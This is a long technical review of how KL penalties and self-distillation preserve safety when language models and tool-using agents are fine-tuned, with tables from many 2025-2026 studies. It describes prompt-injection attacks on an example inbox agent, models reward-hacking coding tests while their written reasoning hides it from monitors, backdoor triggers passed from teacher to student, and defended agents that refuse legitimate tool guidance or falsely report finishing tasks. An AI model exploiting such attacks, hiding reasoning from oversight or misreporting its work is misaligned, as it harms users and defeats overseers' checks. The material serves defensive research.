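Many recent agents are trained without such a penalty. According to Lambert, the 2026 recipes for GLM-5 and the Kimi models omit it. In experiments with TMax, a terminal agent, a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and the final recipe omits it. These recipes instead keep the model close to the version that generated its training runs, which prevents unstable updates but doesn't tie the agent to its original behaviour.

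### Why one strength for every token fails

*Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when developers fine-tune a safe chat model on an ordinary task with some harmful examples mixed in. According to the paper, a single KL penalty on all tokens works poorly because a weak penalty lets the model lose its tendency to refuse, while a strong one also holds back the changes that the task requires.

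A simple calculation illustrates the conflict. Suppose the loss is cross-entropy plus $\lambda$ times the reference-to-model divergence, and the model can set each probability independently. If the reference gives a token probability $q$, and the training data uses it in a share $e$ of cases, the best probability for the trained model is

$$p = \frac{e + \lambda q}{1+\lambda}$$

The table applies this to a refusal that never appears in the data and to a useful answer that always does.

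| Penalty strength $\lambda$ | Refusal (reference 0.90, data 0) | Useful answer (reference 0.20, data 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.93 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.27 |

No single penalty strength in the table both preserves the refusal and trains the model to give the answer. A developer could get both by using a strength of 10 on the refusal tokens and 0.1 on the answer tokens, but only if the software can identify which tokens belong to each.

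### Protecting the first tokens

The simplest rule uses position. The constraint that Qi and colleagues designed in 2024 is strongest on the first few tokens, where harmful fine-tuning changes a chat model most. For a training response $y$ to prompt $x$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t \frac{2}{\beta_t}\log\sigma\!\left(\beta_t\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}\right)$$

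where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ and $\pi_{\text{aligned}}$ is the original chat model. This isn't a separate KL term, but Qi and colleagues derive it from an RL objective with a KL penalty of strength $\beta_t$ at each position.

In practice, the formula multiplies the ordinary training gradient for each token by

$$\frac{2}{1+\rho_t^{\beta_t}}$$

where $\rho_t$ is the token's current probability divided by its original one. The multiplier starts at 1 and shrinks as the token becomes more likely. Once training has tripled a token's probability, the multiplier is 0.95 for $\beta_t = 0.1$ and 0.20 for $\beta_t = 2$. A harmful opening therefore soon stops gaining probability if $\beta_t$ is large.

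Qi and colleagues set $\beta_t$ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. The table compares this with using the same value for every token when fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat. The first two result columns show the attack success rate after fine-tuning on harmful answers and on examples that teach the model complete obedience. The last column shows accuracy after separate training on harmless maths problems. Accuracy before this training was 25.5%.

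| $\beta_t$ | Harmful answers | Obedient identity | Maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 88.9% | 79.5% | 41.7% |
| 0.1 everywhere | 86.2% | 41.6% | 39.4% |
| 0.5 everywhere | 7.2% | 17.1% | 34.8% |
| 2 everywhere | 0.5% | 3.4% | 2.1% |
| Strongest on the first five tokens | 4.6% | 8.1% | 37.4% |

The strong uniform constraint kept the model safe but stopped it from learning maths. Concentrating it on the first five tokens preserved most of the safety and still allowed most of the maths learning.

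Some of the benefit came from a slower start to training. The constraint has no effect at first because every multiplier begins at 1, so Qi and colleagues raised the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps. After training on harmful answers, the attack success rate was 89.4% with the slow start alone, 29.1% with the constraint alone and 4.6% with both. When the training data was a harmless summarisation dataset, the slow start accounted for nearly all of the reduction. It cut the rate from 23.4% to 3.8% alone, while the constraint alone left it at 23.1%.

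An agent's dangerous decision may also come long after its first five tokens, so under a rule based on position, the count would have to restart after each tool output. Even then, the rule would protect the opening of the reasoning and not the start of the tool call.

### Protecting particular words

Wang and colleagues select tokens by vocabulary instead. Their method, PACT, is unrelated to the method of the same name that gradually removes the loss from an agent's reasoning. They have a safe model respond to harmful requests, then compare the probability it gives each possible token with the probability from the model before safety training. A token's weight $d(v)$ is the average difference across all positions. The 50 tokens with the highest weights include "I", "cannot" and "assistant", along with "or" and the comma.

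In the model without safety training, raising the scores of these 50 tokens during generation cut the attack success rate from 33.5% to 0.5%. When the scores of random tokens were raised instead, the rate was 35.0%.

PACT's penalty first reweights the reference model's probabilities within the set $S$ of safety tokens:

$$\tilde p_{\text{ref}}(v) = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(v)\,d(v)}{\sum_{u\in S}p_{\text{ref}}(u)\,d(u)}$$

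It then penalises the divergence from this distribution to the trained model's probabilities on the same tokens:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \frac{3}{|\mathcal{T}|}\sum_{t\in\mathcal{T}}\sum_{v\in S}\tilde p_{\text{ref}}(v)\log\frac{\tilde p_{\text{ref}}(v)}{p_{\text{trained}}(v)}$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is the ordinary task loss and $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of answer positions. Only the reference side is weighted, so as well as preserving the original model, the penalty pushes it to prefer the heavily weighted tokens more than it did originally. For example, if the reference gives two safety tokens equal probability and one has three times the weight of the other, the target distribution is 75% to 25%.

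The main tests used Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned on 4,500 task examples and 500 harmful ones. The table shows task accuracy, then the attack success rate on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests.

| Method | Maths | Film-review sentiment | News topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 56.6%, 7.0% | 87.2%, 7.0% | 83.2%, 7.0% |
| Ordinary SFT | 81.7%, 94.5% | 95.9%, 95.0% | 89.9%, 95.0% |
| Qi and colleagues' constraint | 56.0%, 80.0% | 92.3%, 45.5% | 89.3%, 45.5% |
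| PACT | 80.9%, 29.5% | 92.8%, 20.5% | 89.1%, 13.5% |

PACT gave the best overall balance, though the models were still much less safe than before fine-tuning. The position-based constraint did far worse than in its original tests, possibly because this setup trained only a small add-on to the model. Wang and colleagues also had an interest in showing that their method was better.

A second experiment, on the news task, adds PACT's components one at a time.

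| Penalty | StrongREJECT attacks | HarmBench attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 95.0% |
| Whole vocabulary | 36.7% | 73.0% |
| Only the 50 safety tokens | 25.9% | 69.0% |
| Safety tokens with weights | 18.9% | 51.5% |
| Reference also predicts without the user's prompt | 6.7% | 10.5% |
| Less use of those predictions later in the response | 5.8% | 13.5% |

Restricting PACT's KL penalty to safety tokens reduced successful attacks on HarmBench by only four points. The largest drop came from changing the reference model's input, so the choice of tokens explains only part of PACT's success. PACT mixes the reference model's ordinary predictions with predictions made from the response alone, because a harmful training example can otherwise weaken the reference model's tendency to refuse.

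A simpler method casts further doubt on how much the exact words matter. Bach and Tran (2026), in *Guardrails in Logit Space*, propose Safety Token Regularization, which selects words from typical refusals: "I", "cannot" and "can't". In place of a KL term, it uses the squared change in each token's raw score, or logit:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \frac{\lambda}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(\ell^{\text{base}}_{t,k} - \ell^{\text{trained}}_{t,k}\right)^2$$

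Here $\ell_{t,k}$ is the raw score of safety token $k$ at position $t$. Holding a token's score constant doesn't hold its probability constant. If "cannot" and one rival token start with equal scores and the rival's score rises by 3, the probability of "cannot" falls from 50% to 5% without incurring any penalty.

The method still worked well. After a Llama 2 chat model was fine-tuned on ordinary instructions, 23.7% of its responses to harmful requests were harmful. Holding the score of "I" in place reduced this to 2.9%, and holding "cannot" reduced it to 3.4%. With a larger add-on, the rate fell from 31.7% to 0% for "I" and 0.6% for "cannot". The model fitted the new data almost as well with the penalty, and its evaluation loss rose only from 0.79 to between 0.80 and 0.81.

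Bach and Tran then held the scores of randomly chosen tokens in place, and this also made the model safer. They suggest that holding any token's score in place may preserve some of the original model's general behaviour, but they don't know the mechanism. If so, some of the benefit of a "safety token" penalty comes from slowing change in general. Wang and colleagues' random control doesn't rule this out, because it altered scores during generation rather than the penalty during training. A fair comparison would train with PACT's penalty on 50 random tokens.

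Neither word list transfers easily to agents. An inbox agent can forward the reset code without any change in its probability of "cannot" in ordinary text, and the token that opens a tool call is the same whether the action is safe or harmful.

### Protecting the tokens without task loss

*Entropy-KL Divergence-based Token Masking* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) takes a third approach. It removes the task loss from tokens where imitation seems most likely to distort the model, and applies a KL penalty only to those tokens. It selects the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy, where the model's predictions are most spread out, and the 20% where the model has moved furthest from the reference. The two sets overlap and together cover about 27% of tokens.

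With $M$ as the masked tokens and $U$ as the rest, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{t\in U}\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid y_{<t}) + \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{t\in M}\left[0.05\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) - 0.05\,H(\pi_\theta)\right]$$

where $H$ is the entropy, which the last term keeps from falling. Liu and colleagues added these terms because masking alone didn't keep the predictions stable. The masked tokens still became less varied and moved away from the reference as training on the other tokens changed the model.

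They fine-tuned two Qwen3 models on 3,000 maths solutions. The table averages single-attempt accuracy over four maths benchmarks.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 41.0% | 39.1% |
| No mask, both terms on all tokens | 39.2% | 40.5% |
| Mask, neither term | 39.4% | 41.3% |
| Mask, KL term only | 39.6% | 40.8% |
| Mask, entropy term only | 38.6% | 40.2% |
| Mask, both terms | 41.6% | 43.1% |

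The full method did best for both models, and still did best after further RL training. The KL penalty alone made almost no difference to accuracy, so the result is better evidence for the combination than for the penalty itself. Masking a random 10% of tokens and applying the same KL and entropy terms to them did much worse. On one benchmark, the 4B model scored 35.0% instead of 45.7%. The entropy term may partly explain the drop, because on a random token it can make the model less certain about a correct prediction.

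The method also outperformed ordinary SFT when trained on tool-use examples. On a test of choosing and filling in tool calls, the 4B model scored 86.2% with the method and 84.4% with SFT, and the 8B model scored 88.0% and 86.6%. Neither this test nor the maths tests measured safety.

The method could undermine safety training. When demonstrations teach an agent to refuse a planted instruction that it used to follow, the model probably moves furthest from the reference on the first tokens of the refusal. The rule would then stop training on those tokens and pull them back towards the old behaviour. Whether that is a problem depends on [which behaviour the reference represents](#), so a developer should at least exclude the tokens of the safety decision from the mask.

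### A penalty on written reasoning

A KL penalty on every token has another drawback for agents that reason before acting. In June 2026, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute published preliminary experiments on whether a KL penalty changes how well a model's written reasoning matches its behaviour. They trained open-weight models with RL on coding tasks in an environment with known flaws. The prompt described the flaws and asked the models not to exploit them. The models initially solved fewer than 2% of the tasks and were rewarded mainly for passing the tests. They learned to exploit the flaws despite the instruction.

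The researchers then used an AI monitor to check for mismatches between reasoning and behaviour, such as exploiting a flaw without mentioning it. With a KL penalty of strength 0.02 on all tokens, Olmo-3-32B's reasoning matched its behaviour less often than without the penalty, and this held across three random seeds. For Qwen-2.5-32B, mismatches were already common without the penalty and rose to nearly 100% with it. The KL term made up only 2% to 3% of the total loss.

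The implied reward on each token may explain this. If a model can find an exploit without writing about it, the task reward doesn't depend on the content of the reasoning. The penalty still does, and it is lower when the reasoning resembles that of the reference model, which had not learned to exploit the flaws. The model can then keep its old reasoning and change only its code. Consistent with this, the divergence on reasoning tokens was much lower in the run with mismatched reasoning than in one where the researchers also rewarded matching reasoning.

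Applying the penalty only to the output tokens roughly halved the rate of mismatches. This is the most direct evidence that it matters which tokens are penalized. Some mismatches remained, so the penalty on reasoning isn't the whole cause, and the researchers have no firm explanation for the rest. A run with the penalty only on the reasoning would help separate the effect of penalizing reasoning from that of penalizing output.

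The inbox agent could develop the same fault if its developer applies the penalty to all of its text. A penalty on its 270 reasoning tokens might keep its reasoning looking careful while its tool calls change, and a monitor that reads only the reasoning would miss the change. But removing the penalty isn't clearly safer. In the coding experiments, the models whose reasoning matched their behaviour showed more misalignment on separate tests, perhaps because reasoning openly about exploits made the bad behaviour generalise more.

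The researchers note that their environment had only three fixed flaws, which were easy to exploit, and that harder ones might force a model to reason about them openly. Frontier models may also start with more faithful reasoning. It isn't public whether the leading companies use KL penalties, and Lambert's examples show that some agent developers have dropped them. Those developers could still face a similar problem if they use on-policy distillation, because it trains every token, including those in the reasoning, to match a teacher's predictions.

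## Which behaviour should a safety-trained agent be held close to?

A KL penalty preserves whatever the teacher does, good or bad, in the contexts where the penalty applies. Suppose the teacher is a frozen copy of the inbox agent that forwards the reset code in 40% of attacked runs. A penalty that compares the two models on the attacked inbox pulls the trained agent back towards that 40%. The same frozen copy is a much better teacher when it reads an inbox without the planted instruction, because nothing there prompts it to forward anything.

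At one position, the penalty has the form

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot\mid c_{\text{teacher}}, y_{<t})\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid c_{\text{student}}, y_{<t})\big)$$

where $c_{\text{teacher}}$ and $c_{\text{student}}$ are the texts that the two models read, and $y_{<t}$ is the response so far. Some methods reverse the order of the two distributions. The developer chooses the teacher and both contexts.

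| Purpose | Teacher reads | Student reads |
|---|---|---|
| Keep ordinary behaviour | A harmless inbox | The same inbox |
| Keep aligned behaviour while learning another task | A request that calls for good judgement | The same request |
| Behave normally under attack | A clean inbox | That inbox with a planted instruction |

Dai and colleagues used the top row's design to protect harmless behaviour and a separate loss to train their agent to stop. The bottom row's design also trains a new behaviour, since the agent has to ignore the difference between the two inboxes.

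### Training an agent to behave as if the attack were absent

*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) uses the bottom-row design for single prompts. The model answers a clean prompt and is then trained to give the same answer when a jailbreak or a cue that invites flattery is added to the prompt. *RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to agents, where the attack is in a tool output.

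In the inbox example, the frozen model first summarises a clean inbox. If the run passes an automatic check, the software keeps it. For each token the model wrote, the software also stores the probabilities of the 256 most likely tokens and the combined probability of all the others. The same model then plays the attacker in a separate call. It reads the emails but not the user's request, writes a planted instruction and chooses where to insert it.

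The student then reads the recorded run, with the attack inserted in about half of the training examples. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\sum_{i\in\mathcal{I}(\tau)} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q_i\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid h_i')\big)$$

where $\mathcal{I}(\tau)$ is the set of tokens that the frozen model wrote in run $\tau$, and $q_i$ is its stored distribution at position $i$. The student's history $h_i'$ is either clean or attacked, but $q_i$ always comes from the clean run.

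The next table uses invented probabilities for the point just after the agent has read an attacked inbox.

| Next step | Frozen model, clean inbox | Student, attacked inbox | Push on the student's raw score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start the summary | 0.97 | 0.55 | +0.42 |
| Open another email | 0.02 | 0.05 | −0.03 |
| Forward the code | 0.01 | 0.40 | −0.39 |

The divergence here is 0.50, and the loss moves probability from forwarding to summarising. On the clean inbox, the student begins as an exact copy of the teacher, so the loss starts at zero and grows only if training changes the student's ordinary behaviour.

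The target contains no refusal. The student learns to continue the summary but gets no training in warning the user about the attack.

### How far each objective moves the model

Dhouib and colleagues compared three objectives on Gemma-4-12B, using the same 5,000 attacked trajectories and 313 training steps. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) used fixed responses as targets. Preference training used DPO, which makes a preferred response more likely relative to a rejected response to the same input. Self-distillation used the RAISED loss.

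The drift measurement used 500 general-knowledge, science and maths questions that the original model had answered correctly. Every trained model then predicted the original model's answers token by token. The table gives the average KL divergence per token and includes a second set of runs with 10,000 examples.

| Objective | 5,000 examples: original to trained | 5,000 examples: trained to original | 10,000 examples: original to trained | 10,000 examples: trained to original |
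|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.044 | 0.055 | 0.061 | 0.077 |
| Preference training | 0.029 | 0.030 | 0.037 | 0.040 |
| Self-distillation | 0.0010 | 0.0010 | 0.0016 | 0.0017 |

In the original-to-trained direction, the self-distilled model drifted 44 times less than the SFT model and 29 times less than the preference-trained model. Its most likely next token matched the original model's at 99.3% of positions.

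Preference training can drift because it controls only the gap between two responses. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses. A small step changes those log-probabilities by approximately

$$\Delta\log\pi(y_w) \approx \alpha\left(\lVert g_w\rVert^2 - g_w^\top g_l\right), \qquad \Delta\log\pi(y_l) \approx \alpha\left(g_w^\top g_l - \lVert g_l\rVert^2\right)$$

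where $\alpha$ is positive. In a model with one weight, take $g_w = 1$, $g_l = 2$ and $\alpha = 0.1$. The preferred response loses 0.1 and the rejected one loses 0.2. The gap widens as intended, yet both responses become less likely, and the probability they lose goes to responses that appear nowhere in the pair.

Self-distillation directly minimises the kind of divergence that the test measures, so the size of its advantage is less surprising. The test questions were still new to the trained model, but they involved no tools. Dhouib and colleagues also caution that they have not shown that drift makes agents complete fewer tasks.

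### Where the gain in agent tasks comes from

The main comparison is with SecAlign++, an earlier defence that uses preference training. For each attacked input, the preferred response is the undefended model's answer to the clean instruction, and the rejected response is that model's answer to the planted instruction. Its training data is ordinary text instructions without tool calls. RAISED's final training used 10,000 trajectories that each model generated for itself. The table gives results on the AgentDojo benchmark.

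| Model | Defence | Attack success | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | None | 39.5% | 64.0% | 84.5% |
| Gemma-4-12B | SecAlign++ | 1.1% | 74.8% | 77.3% |
| Gemma-4-12B | RAISED | 1.0% | 80.5% | 83.5% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B | None | 11.7% | 39.9% | 48.5% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B | SecAlign++ | 4.0% | 47.7% | 50.2% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B | RAISED | 0.5% | 46.4% | 50.2% |
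| Qwen3.8-27B | None | 5.8% | 80.0% | 88.7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | SecAlign++ | 1.9% | 84.2% | 88.7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | RAISED | 0.9% | 84.1% | 87.3% |

On Gemma, both defences stop nearly all the attacks, but SecAlign++ lowers ordinary task success by seven points, while RAISED lowers it by only one. SecAlign++ causes no such drop on the other two models. On Qwen, putting markers around tool outputs and telling the model to ignore instructions between them worked as well as RAISED without any training, with 0.9% attack success and 89.7% task success. A developer whose model already resists most attacks may therefore gain little from this training, at least against the fixed attacks in AgentDojo.

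SecAlign++ and RAISED also differ in their training data, so Dhouib and colleagues ran a separate comparison on Gemma that changes one thing at a time. The comparison includes AgentDyn, a benchmark in which tool outputs sometimes contain instructions that the agent should follow. The table shows success rates on tasks without an attack, where the undefended model scored 84.5% and 61.7%. Attack success was at most 2.3% in every row.

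| Training data | Objective | AgentDojo | AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text instructions | Preference training (SecAlign++) | 77.3% | 45.6% |
| Existing tool-use dataset | SFT | 73.2% | 17.5% |
| Existing tool-use dataset | Preference training | 79.1% | 48.6% |
| Existing tool-use dataset | Self-distillation | 80.1% | 55.5% |
| Self-generated tasks | Preference training | 82.2% | 55.6% |
| Self-generated tasks | Self-distillation (RAISED) | 83.5% | 60.0% |

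Most of the advantage over SecAlign++ comes from better data. On AgentDojo, switching preference training from text instructions to self-generated agent tasks, which also changes the input format, adds 4.9 points. Replacing preference training with self-distillation adds another 1.3. On AgentDyn, the two steps add 10.0 and 4.4 points. Self-distillation did better on both datasets, but a 29-fold difference in drift came with a fairly small difference in completed tasks.

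### Agents that stop acting on tool outputs

The low AgentDyn scores suggest that earlier defences have a side effect. An agent that has learned to resist instructions in tool outputs may also ignore legitimate guidance there.

In one task, the user asks the agent to change an account password, and a tool sends a verification code to the inbox. The undefended agent reads the code and finishes the task. The defended agent stops and asks the user for the code, even though its instructions say to complete the task without further help. In other cases the defended agent claims to have finished when it hasn't, or tells the user to retry a call it could have retried itself.

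Dhouib and colleagues attribute this to unbalanced training. The loss repeatedly trains the model not to follow planted instructions in tool outputs but rarely trains it to follow good ones, so the model can easily reduce the loss by ignoring all guidance from tools.

They describe seven such tasks for Gemma and four for Nemotron, all without attacks. The SFT models failed all eleven. SecAlign++ failed four on Gemma and two on Nemotron, while the undefended models and RAISED completed every one. They chose tasks that the original model could do and at least one defended model could not, and designed seven of the eleven themselves. The examples therefore show that the fault exists, but not how common it is.

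RAISED addresses the problem through its choice of training tasks. Many of its self-generated tasks require the model to act on something a tool returned, such as a corrected record name after an error or a further step the user never mentioned. Some of this guidance is worded like an attack, so the model can't use tone to tell guidance from attacks. When Dhouib and colleagues removed these patterns and let the model generate tasks freely, success without attacks fell from 83.5% to 80.8% on AgentDojo and from 60.0% to 56.7% on AgentDyn, about the same as with the existing dataset. Matching the old model protects an ability better when the training tasks require that ability.

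### Scoring what the agent writes under attack

RAISED trains the student on text that the frozen model generated. In *SecOPD* (Peng, Lian and colleagues, 2026), the student generates its own response to the attacked input, and the frozen model scores each token of that response given the clean input. A token's advantage is the frozen model's log-probability for it minus the student's, as in Kong and colleagues' on-policy distillation.

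If the student opens a forwarding call with probability 0.40, and the frozen model would do so with probability 0.01, the advantage is −3.69. If the student gives a word in the summary probability 0.80 and the frozen model gives it 0.90, the advantage is +0.12. Training can therefore encourage some tokens in a response and discourage others, which helps when the agent does both the user's task and the attacker's.

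The frozen model's predictions also depend on the student's earlier tokens. Once the response contains half a forwarding call, the frozen model may give the other half a fairly high probability, so most of the correction probably falls on the tokens that start the call.

Peng and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-27B on 19,000 text examples without tools. They tested it on SEP, a set of text tasks with planted instructions, using an adaptive attack called PISmith. PISmith trains a separate attacking model against each defended model, then gives the attacker ten attempts per task. The table's other columns show results on AgentDojo with its standard fixed attack. Meta-SecAlign is the defence that Dhouib and colleagues call SecAlign++.

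| Defence | Adaptive attacks on text tasks | Attacks on agent | Agent tasks completed under attack | Agent tasks completed without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.9% | 26.7% | 74.0% | 92.8% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 94.0% | 5.5% | 90.7% | 92.8% |
| RL (GRPO) with a KL anchor | 61.2% | 0.7% | 79.2% | 82.5% |
| SecOPD | 9.0% | 4.7% | 79.8% | 90.7% |

SecOPD is far ahead against adaptive attacks on text, but the case for using it on agents is much weaker. On agents, it blocks slightly more attacks than Meta-SecAlign, but its task completion rate under attack is 11 percentage points lower, and attackers still succeeded in 24.8% of cases in AgentDojo's Slack workspace. Peng and colleagues did not run the adaptive attack on agents. Dhouib and colleagues tried PISmith on theirs, but in most cases the attacker earned no reward to learn from. They treat this as a failed test rather than evidence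 of robustness, and claim protection only against fixed attacks.

In the RL row, the agent lost 10 points of ordinary task success despite an anchor on harmless data. Half of the training examples contained attacks, and the agent was rewarded for resisting them. The other half were harmless and were used only to penalise drift from the original model. The anchor covered only text, which might explain why tool use suffered, but the quality of the model's answers on clean SEP tasks also fell, from 88.0% to 79.5%. The penalty may have been too weak, but we can't tell how much it helped without a run that omits it.

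Training an agent to match its clean behaviour can make attacks harder to detect. Peng and colleagues report that the trained model doesn't mention the planted instruction in its reasoning, which could hamper a monitor that checks the reasoning for signs of an attack. An inbox agent trained this way would summarise the emails correctly without reporting that one of them was an attack. A developer who wants a warning would need a teacher whose responses include one.

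### A teacher with a safety instruction

When the user's own request is harmful, the teacher can't be given a clean version of it. In *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) instead instructed the frozen teacher to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones helpfully. The student doesn't get this instruction. It writes its own response, and the loss compares the two models at every token of that response. The method aims to reduce the "safety tax", the reasoning ability that models often lose in safety training.

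This method works only if the instruction changes the teacher's behaviour. Fu and colleagues measure this change with a flip rate, the share of harmful requests where the instruction turns an unsafe answer into a safe one. The table compares a weak instruction with a strong one that rules out partial and "educational" answers. The results are averages over several runs, each with 96 harmful prompts and between 96 and 960 harmless ones.

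| Model | Instruction | Flip rate | Harmful answers after training | Harmless prompts refused after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | Weak | 11% | 73.0% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Strong | 78% | 5.1% | 23.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Weak | 19% | 41.9% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Strong | 66% | 9.3% | 19.0% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | Weak | 9% | 75.8% | 4.1% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | Strong | 54% | 34.7% | 16.5% |

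If the teacher still answers harmful requests, the student does too. Fu and colleagues state that stronger instructions brought no corresponding rise in over-refusal, but refusals of harmless prompts from the WildJailbreak dataset rose a lot (last column). Those refusal rates varied a lot between runs.

With 40,000 prompts, the method beat ordinary SFT on refusals that the same model had written. Across five models, none of which used tools, it scored an average of 4.0 points higher on a combined measure of safety and over-refusal, and 3.0 points higher on reasoning. Attacks that supply the start of a harmful answer succeeded less often against all five models, but PAIR attacks succeeded more often against three. Over-refusal remained a problem for some models. Qwen3-1.7B went from refusing none of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts to refusing 20.8% of them, compared with 7.6% under SFT.

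A student can become safer than its teacher. In *EOPSA* (2026), which refines this approach, two small students had safety gains that were 137% and 103% of those their teachers got from the instruction. But a poor teacher can also harm the training. *Constitutional On-Policy Safe Distillation* (2026) describes runs where the student's writing lost its variety, and attributes this to the teacher, which was given a written set of principles. The pressure to avoid unsafe text had also constrained ordinary expression.

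### Keeping a model aligned while it learns something else

A developer may also want to protect good behaviour while training for another purpose. Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues, in *Selective Generalization*, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice, which is known to make models misbehave on unrelated subjects. They tried to confine the bad behaviour to medicine using about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers.

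Mixing those examples into the training data slightly reduced general alignment. Giving them more weight improved alignment but weakened the medical training. A KL penalty towards the original model on the same examples gave a better trade-off between the two, as did preference training with aligned and misaligned answers, but no method removed the trade-off.

The KL penalty had an unfair advantage, which came up in the online discussion of the work. At any one position, the average loss on tokens sampled from the reference model is

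$$-\sum_v p_{\text{ref}}(v)\log p_\theta(v) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,p_\theta) + H(p_{\text{ref}})$$

The entropy $H(p_{\text{ref}})$ doesn't depend on $\theta$, so if the original model had written the 300 answers, mixing them in would on average give the same gradient as the penalty, only with more noise. But the original model hadn't written them, and some were just the better of two answers. Mixing therefore taught the model to imitate mediocre answers, while the penalty only compared the trained model with the original on those answers. Azarbal and colleagues agree that the comparison between mixing and the penalty should be repeated with answers from the original model.

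*Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) supports the penalty with the more general argument that a refusal used as an SFT target specifies one token at each position, while the aligned model's full distribution also includes the probabilities of the alternatives.

The choice of examples limits either method. In a second experiment, a small Gemma model learned to find greatest common divisors from data in which the user's proposed answer was always right. The model became better at maths but also began to confirm wrong answers. Examples that corrected false claims about capital cities did not stop this; only examples that corrected wrong divisors did. By the same logic, a KL penalty computed on chat refusals might do little to preserve an inbox agent's caution with tool calls.

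The protection may also be short-lived. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) cites evidence that broad misalignment returns after a little further training without the penalty.

### When the teacher is unsafe

All the methods that use a frozen copy of the agent inherit its faults. If the original inbox agent sometimes invents a meeting or emails the wrong person on a clean inbox, RAISED trains the student to do the same on both clean and attacked inboxes. Dhouib and colleagues therefore describe RAISED as a defence against attacks, not as general safety training.

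One remedy is to use a better teacher. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) distils a model that learned safety during pretraining into a similar model that did not. *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (2026) describes ROPD, a method for models damaged by malicious fine-tuning. ROPD divides the training signal between the original safe model and a teacher for the task.

A teacher can pass ordinary safety tests and still be dangerous. In *Does On-Policy Distillation for Safety Pose Backdoor Risks?*, Luo, Qi and colleagues (2026) built teachers that refuse harmful requests unless a secret trigger appears in the prompt. They then distilled these teachers into clean Qwen2.5 models, using 1,000 ordinary prompts and a small share of prompts containing the trigger.

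With a 3% share, the trigger made a 3-billion-parameter student comply with about 67% of harmful requests, and a 7-billion-parameter one with about 50%. Without the trigger, both complied with less than 5%, which was lower than before training, so a developer who ran only standard tests would have seen an improvement. With only ten triggered prompts, the smaller student's compliance when triggered was near zero after eight passes through the data but about 67% after sixteen.

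This attack needs both a corrupted teacher and triggered prompts in the training data, and it was harder when the teacher was larger than the student. When triggered prompts made up 1% of the data, students with larger teachers never learned the backdoor. Luo and colleagues also tried limiting how strongly any one token can be reinforced or suppressed, which delayed the transfer in some settings but did not reliably prevent it.

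A safe teacher can become unsafe if it changes during training. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) used the current model as its own teacher, so each update also changed the teacher. The teacher's prompt also contained a harmless cue, such as "Excellent". They trained on 20 harmful prompts, all of which the model answered safely at the start. On a separate set of harmful prompts, Qwen3-14B's compliance rose from 31% to 97% when it trained on text written with the cue, and Phi-4's rose from 26% to 94%. Training on text written without the cue had a smaller effect. These results come from the most harmful checkpoint in each run that still wrote coherent text.

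Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that the cue slightly changes the first tokens of the response and that repeated updates amplify the change. For example, if a model complies with 5% of harmful requests and the cue adds 0.2 to the log-odds of complying, a student that matches a frozen teacher ends at 6%. If each round's student becomes the next teacher and the cue adds another 0.2 every time, compliance reaches 74% after 20 rounds. Freezing the teacher would prevent this build-up, but the student would still learn the cue's one-time effect on the teacher. The effect also depends on which cue is used, since "Do not help with my request" caused no comparable rise in compliance.

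## Does exposure bias explain why agents fail after training on demonstrations?

A demonstration shows an agent what to do after a series of correct steps. When the agent runs by itself, it must continue from its own steps, including any mistakes. This mismatch, known as exposure bias, is a common explanation for why some agents imitate demonstrations well but fail on long tasks. The mismatch applies even to RAISED, whose student trains on runs that a frozen copy of the agent generated.

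The theory shows that exposure bias can do severe damage in the worst case. Researchers still disagree about whether the damage is usually severe, and most of the evidence from agents concerns capability rather than safety.

### The mismatch between training and use

*Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues, 2015) described the problem for networks that write text, such as image captions. In training, the network predicts each word from the correct previous words. In use, it predicts from its own previous words, so an early mistake can put it in a situation that did not occur in training. *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015) named this exposure bias. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) makes the same criticism of current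 SFT, which treats every earlier step in an example as correct.

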